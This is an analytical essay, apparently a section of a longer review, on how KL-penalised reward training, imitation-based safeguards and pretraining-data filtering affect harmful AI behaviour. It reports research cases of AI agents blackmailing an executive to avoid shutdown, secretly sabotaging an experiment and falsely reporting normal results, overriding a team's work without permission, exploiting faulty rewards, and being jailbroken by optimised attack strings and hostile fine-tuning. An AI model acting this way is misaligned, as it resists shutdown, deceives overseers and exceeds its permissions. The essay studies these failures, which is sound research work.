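In reinforcement learning, a developer gives each response x a reward r(x). With enough training, the model may find responses that earn a high reward by exploiting faults in the scoring. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they began with, so that training maximises

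average reward − β × KL divergence of the new model from the old one

A larger β makes it more costly to move away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the formula for the model that does best on this measure:

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic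 checks of correctness.

Suppose a base model responds harmfully 1 per cent of the time, and harmful responses score 7 units of reward/β below the others. Since exp(−7) is about 0.0009, the harmful rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.0009 per cent, or roughly 1 in 100,000. The table gives the result for other penalties and for a base model with half the harmful rate.

| Penalty, in units of reward/β | Final rate if the base model's rate is 1% | Final rate if the base model's rate is 0.5% |
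|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 730 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 14 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 240 million |

Halving the base model's rate of dangerous behaviour also halves the rate after reward training, so the pretraining data still matters. But a developer could get the same reduction by raising the penalty by 0.7 units.

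Post-training with a KL penalty for moving away from the old model only reweights that model's output, so it never brings a rate to exactly zero. However, the penalty does very little to keep the rate up. The KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining, so the penalty for a rate of zero is finite. Completely dropping a behaviour with a 1 per cent rate gives a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, compared with ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, for making that behaviour certain.

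The formula gives the result of training that works perfectly. In practice, a model receives no penalty for a behaviour it never shows during training, so very rare behaviours can go uncorrected. The scoring can also be wrong. If it gave harmful responses 3 units more than other responses, their rate would rise from 1 to about 17 per cent.

### Imitation as a cap on harm

In the argument about a minimum rate, imitation is the source of the danger, but other researchers have tried to use it as a safeguard. Careful people seldom do serious harm, so a system that stays close to an imitation of them should seldom do so either.

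Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. For example, if the imitator proposes 1,000 actions, the system ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks one at random from the best 100. If one of the 1,000 actions is harmful, the system has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, even if it ranks first.

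If a fraction p of the imitator's actions is harmful and the system picks from the best fraction f, the rate of harm is at most p/f. With p at 1 in 10,000, picking from the best 10 per cent caps the rate at 1 in 1,000, and picking from the best 1 per cent caps it at 1 in 100. This is because no action can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the imitator. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this property as a lemma. The cap applies to any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to define.

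A cap of p/f is useful only if p is small. If f is 1 per cent, an imitator that does harm 1 per cent of the time gives no guarantee. A cleaner corpus could therefore be valuable for a quantilizer even if ordinary reward training made little use of it.

The cap also weakens quickly over several steps. If the system picks from the best 10 per cent at each of five steps, a sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely as it was under the imitator. A five-step fraud that the imitator would commit once in a million attempts could occur once in ten. Ranking complete plans instead of single steps avoids this, but MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of imitator.

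Carey tested quantilizing on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line, but the reward measured only how far to the right it was. A system that maximised the reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. The maximisers exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers scored better on the intended goals. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These experiments support the view that quantilizing is better than unrestrained optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

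### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that, when unsure, asks the person it is imitating what to do. It keeps many candidate models of that person and weights each one by how well it has predicted her actions so far. For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to that action.

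Suppose there are two leading candidate models of a bookkeeper. One gives a 90 per cent chance that she would pay a certain invoice and a 10 per cent chance that she would hold it back, while the other gives 70 and 30 per cent. The imitator pays the invoice 70 per cent of the time, holds it back 10 per cent of the time, and asks her in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. As long as the true model of the bookkeeper is among the leading candidates, the imitator is never more likely than she is to take an action on its own, so it will never forge a signature if she never would.

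Cohen and colleagues prove that their imitator asks for help less often over time. In a simulated travel agency, it had to recommend restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 490 times per run, on about 4 per cent of its recommendations, and no client left.

They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the person always acted herself remains unlikely when the imitator acts. But the upper limit they prove for the event's probability is very loose. Even in a favourable case with two possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of 10 per cent on the true model and a cut-off of 0.01 for the leading candidates, the limit is below 100 per cent only for events that the person would cause with a probability of less than about one in 10^7,400. The theorem shows that such an imitator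 is possible in principle, but does not provide a usable safety margin.

The proofs also require the true model of the person to be among the candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues consider infeasible in many settings. An imitator is only as safe as the person it imitates, and a model trained on the web imitates a mixture of everyone whose writing is in the corpus, including fraudsters.

### Why closeness to a learned imitator may not be enough

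A developer who cannot build such a cautious imitator might train an ordinary one to imitate trustworthy people, then use the KL penalty to keep a reward-seeking system close to it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this could fail if the system is good enough at finding high rewards.

A system that stays close to an imitator may still act very differently from the people the imitator learned from. Suppose a company's treasurer would never send its reserves to an unknown account. A limited sample of her decisions doesn't rule out such a transfer, so an imitator trained on that sample might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. That is a small prediction error, but a system trained for reward can make the transfer certain while diverging from the imitator by ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. If the total divergence allowed is 10 nats, the system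 can make any course of action certain if the imitator gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. With 20 nats, the threshold falls to 1 in 485 million.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and favours short ones. For any program that describes the people's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then maximises reward. Both fit the past equally well, so more data cannot separate them until the event happens. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, and a system can switch to it while diverging from the imitator by at most about 14 nats. This limit does not depend on how well the people behaved, so the danger would remain even if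 nobody in the corpus had ever done any harm.

They also tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. A copy of the model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The researchers limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then did the same. Each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5, and many quick empty replies added up to a high reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a conversation contains several empty turns, the base model also assigns a high probability to more of them.

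The teacher with 10 nats adopted the same habit less consistently. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the system had moved further from human behaviour than its distance from the base model implied. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat one 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat one 89 per cent of the time.

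The silent teacher in the experiment is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, and the idealised imitator in the theorem could never run on a real computer. The experiment still confirms that a reward-seeking system can exploit simple behaviours to which its base model assigns a low but nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the imitator that asks for help as the base model, because a system that stays close to it would also stay close to the people it imitates. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

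### Situations that training misses

Ordinary safety training is also weak in new situations. Suppose reward training applies the penalty of 7 units in 99.9 per cent of situations and leaves the other 0.1 per cent at the old rate of 1 per cent. Those untouched situations contribute 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to an overall rate of about 1 in 52,000. This is slightly more than all the other situations contribute combined.

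| Share of situations left untouched | Overall rate with a penalty of 7 | Overall rate with a penalty of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 120 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 10,000 |

A stronger penalty does little once most of the remaining dangerous behaviour comes from situations that post-training doesn't affect. If u is the share of such situations and p is the rate of dangerous behaviour in them, the overall rate cannot fall below u × p. This is the most plausible form of premise 4, the claim that post-training cannot remove the inherited rate. Unlike a stronger penalty, filtering the pretraining data could lower this minimum, since halving p would halve it.

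The calculation treats each situation as either fully trained or untouched, but training in one situation usually affects similar ones. The untouched situations may also be unusual ones with a high rate of harmful responses. If that rate were 20 per cent, leaving 0.1 per cent of situations untouched would produce one harmful response in 5,000.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic believes it found such a gap in its own models. In a 2025 test, an AI agent handling a company's email learned that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The testers designed the scenario to make blackmail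 tempting, so these are not rates for ordinary use, where Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models:

1. Anthropic's training in good conduct had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for skills, had produced it as a side effect.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

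They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but the blackmail test involved an agent that could send emails.

Some of their evidence supports this directly. When they ran a smaller version of the safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off. They then kept the same harmful requests but added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. The model improved faster on the tests even though the tools were never useful for the task, so the broader coverage evidently helped.

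In a scenario that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had taught the model to associate good conduct with the Claude character, and that the model moved closer to its pretraining prior when it played another character. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects one character from many. But the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the behaviour.

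The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning improved behaviour and did not undo the benefits of earlier safety training. But they tested this on training tasks aimed at harmlessness, the ones most likely to improve behaviour. The test therefore cannot rule out that training for coding or other skills had worsened it.

### What lowered the rate

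Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the tests, using about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had a chance to misbehave and did not. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as a reminder to respect established rules and be open about its reasoning, and deleted the instruction before training. The responses now tended to discuss why the harmful option was wrong. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on a set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

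Training on a different kind of data produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the large set. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

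They also tried to change the pretraining prior. They trained a base model on machine-written documents about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described everyday conversations. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, and this kind of persistence also matters for filtering.

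The formula for reward training puts these results on a common scale, although most of this training used examples instead of rewards. The last column of the table shows the penalty, in units of reward/β, that would have reduced the rate by the same amount.

| Added training | Rate before | Rate after | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 22% | 15% | 0.5 |
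| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons | 22% | 3% | 2.2 |
| A larger set with reasons | 22% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Constitution documents and positive stories | 65% | 19% | 2.1 |

The first three rows are averages over three tests, and the last is for blackmail alone in a different set-up, so its percentages can't be compared with those in the other rows. All four penalties are well below the 7 units in the earlier example. Even with the best of these methods, the model would still have misbehaved in about 1 in 100 runs of a test designed to provoke misbehaviour.

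### What a score of zero means

Anthropic's released models have done better than these experimental ones. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test and never blackmails anyone in it.

Later training cut the rate of blackmail in this test from 96 per cent to a level too low to detect. This is good evidence against the claim that pretraining fixed a high minimum rate for this situation. Any minimum that remains must be far below 96 per cent.

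A low blackmail rate on the test is weaker evidence about how a model behaves in other situations. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on scenarios like the test can thus eliminate the behaviour that developers measure while leaving much of the misbehaviour in other situations. Opus 4.5 and later models did not train on those scenarios, so their scores are more informative.

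Later models may also behave well because their training data included the Kyle scenario and they recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by choosing models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario.

Agents still misbehave in newer scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed agents from several companies in a simulated AI laboratory where the team was about to run an experiment that the agent being tested had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In the run the paper describes in detail, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally.

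None of the five Claude models in this test secretly sabotaged the work, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed it without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. These models all come from the period of perfect scores on blackmail tests. Openly overriding a team is less serious than blackmail, and some people might approve of it, but it is still unauthorised.

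Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, so their figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real work. A model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

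A perfect score therefore shows that post-training can suppress a harmful behaviour in situations where developers have found it and worked on it. The overall minimum rate depends on the situations they have missed. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Whether science fiction was to blame

News coverage focused on where the behaviour came from. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) put the explanation in its headline, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic as attributing it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical report is more cautious, saying the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

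The evidence for this is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not remove any bad ones. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. The researchers compared the model trained on their first set of stories with one that had skipped this step, not with one trained on the same amount of neutral fiction. They are also unsure which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

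The models' written reasoning suggests another possible cause. In a version of the test where the AI's goal was to serve American interests, one model argued that a shutdown would end its ability to do so, and that the affair gave it leverage. A model could reach that conclusion from its goal and the facts in the emails without having read any stories about murderous computers. But characters in such stories reason in much the same way, so we can't tell from the transcript whether the model was drawing on them.

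The two explanations differ on how much filtering would help. Suppose the model blackmails in proportion to the share of AI characters in its training data that are bad. A rate of 65 per cent would then correspond to 65 bad characters for every 35 good ones, and either adding 242 good characters or deleting 57 of the bad ones would lower it to 19 per cent. But if the model blackmails because the test gives it a goal and an obstacle, training on good stories might still make it more restrained, while deleting the bad ones would change little. Anthropic's results are compatible with both explanations.

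## Whether filtering lowers harmful behaviour

Anthropic's experiments with stories about good AI systems only added text to a model's training. To test the effect of removing text, other researchers have trained otherwise similar models on corpora with different amounts of harmful material. Base models write less abuse when less of their training text is toxic. But some models trained on very clean text are harder to make safe afterwards, and the largest improvements have come from adding text.

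### Less toxic text, less toxic output

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, an early study of this kind, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared how a corpus's age, sources and filters affect the finished model. They concluded that developers may have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that is better at identifying toxic text. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of the pretraining data but did not eliminate them.

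To study this trade-off, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, which increased the whole corpus from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

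The models then continued 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of half-sentences from the web, and ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. An automatic scorer rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. Scores on RealToxicityPrompts averaged 31 without any 4chan text in the training data and 46 with 10 per cent, while those on ToxiGen averaged 41 and 50.

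This supports the idea that a base model's output reflects the text it was trained on. But the scores are far from proportional to the amount of 4chan text, since the model trained on none still scored 41 on ToxiGen. Many of the prompts invite abuse, and C4 is not as clean as the experimenters assumed, since Mendu and colleagues' labeller flagged 2.1 per cent of its pages as toxic. The experiment therefore compares a little toxic text with a great deal, and provides weaker evidence about what would happen if developers removed the last few per cent.

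### Learning to recognise abuse

Li, Chen and colleagues argue that toxic text has a benefit that appears only after post-training. Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. They represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and suppressing one concept disturbs others. The researchers suspected that rare concepts overlap most. In a toy model that fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the rare patterns overlapped less as their share of the training data grew.

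They found a modest effect of the same kind in the larger models. They trained simple classifiers to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activity of individual attention heads, the components that relate each word to earlier ones. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The model with 4chan text also had more heads on which the classifiers were very accurate, which matters more for steering.

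Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it generates text. Li, Chen and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 of the model's 384 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. Steering can damage a model's general ability, so the table includes the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Steering | ToxiGen score | RealToxicityPrompts score | Prediction loss |
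|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one that was not. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss much more, so it is fairer to compare the two at similar loss. With medium steering (loss 2.85), the 4chan model scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, against 19.8 for the other model with strong steering (loss 2.88). On RealToxicityPrompts, the two are almost level at these settings, with 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the other. This difference between the tests may be partly because the researchers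 trained their classifiers on ToxiGen statements.

The comparison is cleaner after direct preference optimisation, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. The model pretrained without 4chan text then scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model pretrained with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0. The two models had almost the same prediction loss. After supervised fine-tuning, they differed by only about two points on each test.

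Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters that a program had optimised to break the model's safeguards. With strong steering, 46 per cent of attacks succeeded on the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5 per cent on the model trained with it. With only 200 requests, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The best share of 4chan text in these experiments was about 10 to 15 per cent, several times the toxic share that auditors find in web corpora. The researchers don't recommend that figure to others. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens may learn what abuse looks like from a much smaller share. The experiments measured abusive language, so they don't show whether a model needs text about fraud in its pretraining data before it can be trained not to commit it.

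### Keeping only the safest text

Maini and colleagues tested a much stricter filter on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on educational web pages, mathematics and code, then post-trained them on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless extra training can undo safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

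| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on text scoring 4 or 5 added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags in unsafe text added | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The filter kept only text scored 0, meaning suitable for any audience, so it removed even pages that briefly mentioned a crime. The model had probably read very little about wrongdoing, including why it is wrong.

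The explanation is plausible, but a five-point difference is weak evidence for it because two training runs can differ by chance. The series also lacks the most relevant case, a model trained on everything except text scoring 4 or 5, the two least safe levels. That filter would remove many harmful plans but keep most discussion of them.

The later steps added rewritten text and refusals, which contain lessons as well as information. The rewritten text explains a sensitive subject in a careful setting, such as a parent telling a child about a photograph of a lynching. In the refusals, someone asks for help with something harmful and an assistant declines. These conversations closely resemble the test, so the fall from 33.6 to 25.1 per cent shows the value of starting safety training early more than that of a clean corpus.

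During pretraining, the researchers scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half that are most likely, by the model's predictions, to lead to the tag. When the team introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30 per cent, nearly four times the rate with tagging in pretraining.

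The differences were much smaller before the maths training. Maini and colleagues describe all the models' rates at that point as near zero, but they also say that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the maths training, which would mean it started at about 10 per cent. A developer who tested the models only after safety training might have concluded that the pretraining data made little difference.

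### Labelling harm as it appears

In *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues describe another way to label harmful text. They split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to judge whether each one was safe. After each passage, they inserted a short note marking it as safe or naming the kind of harm, and they ended the document after the first unsafe passage and its note. A model trained on this text learns to write the same kind of notes about its own output and to stop when it has written something unsafe.

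They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in this format and compared it with an ordinary model and with Maini and colleagues' released model. All three refused nearly every direct harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, as an attacker might. The attack success rate rose above 75 per cent for both comparison models. With the search procedure that avoids warning tags, the released model's rate fell but was still above 60 per cent. The model with safety notes stayed at 7 per cent.

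Two precautions contributed to that result. The researchers mixed 30 examples from the model's original training into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a safety note. A company that controls access to its model can do both. Without them, the rate was 79.5 per cent after hostile fine-tuning and about 21 per cent after harmless fine-tuning, so the method offers little protection once anyone can download and retrain the model.

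The same researchers used an artificial world of drugs and symptoms to show why filtering can fail. In this world, "drug B leads to heart failure" is a legitimate warning, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful because it answers the question of someone who wants to cause heart failure. The researchers trained small models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements and filtered this data in two ways.

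When only the harmful statements were removed from the training data, the model still gave harmful answers 31 per cent of the time if a tester wrote the first words of the reply, and 43 per cent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It had evidently learned to reverse the warnings left in the data. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. Removing only the harmful statements and adding safety notes gave rates of 8 and 2 per cent respectively, with accuracy at 75 per cent.

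Inferring harmful statements from safe ones is unusually easy in the artificial world, because every harmful statement reverses a safe one. Real plans often need many steps that a model could not infer as easily. Still, a pharmacist's list of side effects is useful to a poisoner, and a filter could prevent that use only by removing the list.

### Removing talk of AI

Tice and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 6.9-billion-parameter models each trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave worse as an AI assistant, so their filter removed text about AI and kept nearly all writing about human crime and violence.

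The filter used a word list to remove any document that mentioned a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, a company such as OpenAI or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. They accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. For example, the filter removed a news report on a university meeting about the ethics of military AI.

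Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 short scenarios to test the models, based on AI safety articles and a textbook. Each scenario offers an AI system two actions. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. On the scenarios based on articles, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered one 31 per cent. On the textbook scenarios, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent.

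Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent doesn't mean that it would scheme in nearly half of real situations. Small models also tend to favour an option because of its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, which moves the score of a model with this bias towards 50 per cent, and the bias was strongest in the unfiltered model. But position bias probably explains little of the gap. If position alone decided a fifth of the unfiltered model's answers, its rate on the others would still be about 44 per cent.

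The filter seems to have reduced misaligned choices, but only partly. In a hand-labelled sample, it caught all 230 documents about AI systems or other intelligent beings in conflict with people. If the misaligned choices had come mainly from such documents, removing them should have cut the rate by much more than a third. The remaining rate of 31 per cent may come from guessing, or from what the model has read about ambitious and deceitful people.

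Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than filtering. The researchers produced millions of documents in which an AI system faces a situation like those in the test, considers the misaligned action and rejects it. When these made up about 1 per cent of the training data, the rate on the article questions fell from 45 to 9 per cent. In units of reward/β, that equals a penalty of 2.1, compared with 0.6 for the filter. The documents covered the same situations as the article questions, so that result overstates the benefit. But the rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

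Stories about kind AI systems, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, helped far less than the targeted documents. This conflicts with the suggestion by Kutasov and colleagues that any stories about ethical AI might be enough. Tice and colleagues think that stories may devote too many words to plot and scenery, or that a model of this size may not be able to apply everyday kindness to a high-stakes decision.

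### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, in which about 175,000 of some 2.4 million examples were safety examples. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the article questions, as a percentage. For the last column, the researchers told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
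|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Talk of AI removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Talk of AI removed, good examples added | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74 | 46 | 43 |

The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instruction, while the benefit of the good examples mostly remained. Combining filtering with good examples gave the base model the lowest rate in the table, but after post-training the combination was no longer clearly better than adding good examples alone. The good examples also kept most of their effect after further training on code and multiple-choice questions.

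The two rows with bad examples do not fit easily with a simple rule that more bad text means worse behaviour. The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct, as in the 4chan experiments. But the model trained on a tenth as much of this text, all at the end of pretraining, was much worse both before and after post-training, so counting the bad documents would rank these two models in the wrong order.

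An unfiltered corpus does not set a minimum of even 34 per cent. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training focused on misuse by users, while the test concerns deception and power-seeking by the AI. OLMo 3, a model of similar size with more extensive post-training, chose the misaligned action 13 to 15 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, a much larger model from OpenAI, did so less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest.

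### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments removed different things and then measured different things.

| Experiment | Text removed | What the test measures | Rate or score with the text | Rate or score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues, base model | 4chan posts, 10% of the corpus | Abusive continuations (ToxiGen) | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| The same, after preference training | 4chan posts, 10% of the corpus | Abusive continuations (ToxiGen) | 27.5 | 38.9 |
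| Maini and colleagues | Everything except the safest text | Compliance with harmful requests after safety and maths training | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Tice and colleagues, base model | Talk of AI | Choice between two actions | 45% | 31% |
| The same, after post-training | Talk of AI | Choice between two actions | 35% | 31% |

Removing harmful text lowered the rate of harmful behaviour for both base models but raised it in two of the three tests on models with further training. A base model can continue a rude sentence without identifying it as rude, so training on less abuse can only help. But an assistant must identify a request as harmful before refusing it, and post-training can teach this more easily if the model has already learned to recognise harm.

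Suppose a base model produces harmful output 10 per cent of the time, and post-training lets it catch 95 per cent of those cases. The final rate is 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that filtering the pretraining data halves the base model's rate to 5 per cent, but the model recognises harm less well and catches only 80 per cent of cases after post-training. The final rate is then 1 per cent, twice the rate without filtering. In this example, filtering lowers the final rate only if the model still catches more than 90 per cent of cases.

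The strictness of the filter matters for the same reason. Tice and colleagues removed text about only one subject, so their models could still learn about lies and betrayal from text about people. This may be why their filter did no harm after post-training. The filter that kept only text suitable for any audience removed nearly all text about lies and betrayal. If models can learn to recognise harm from a few examples, a moderate filter could lower the inherited rate without making models much worse at recognising harm.

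The text that replaces the removed documents also affects the result. Tice and colleagues replaced them with repeats of other documents. Li, Chen and colleagues instead added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of C4, so the models trained on more 4chan posts also had more training text in total. Maini and colleagues got their improvements by replacing harmful passages with explanations, refusals and moral lessons, so we can't tell from their best result what filtering alone would do.

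None of the experiments removed harmful planning content as a category. 4chan posts contain far more insults than plans, and the AI filter would have kept a novel about a swindler if it didn't mention robots. The experiments show that changing the pretraining data can change behaviour after post-training, but they do not measure how much of an assistant's misconduct comes from harmful planning text in its corpus.

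### What filters remove by mistake

Filters also remove text that developers would want to keep. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven common filters to five samples of Common Crawl pages and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of the mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West, the figures were 3.0 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 per cent of the mentions of any group, but usually a larger share for women than for men.

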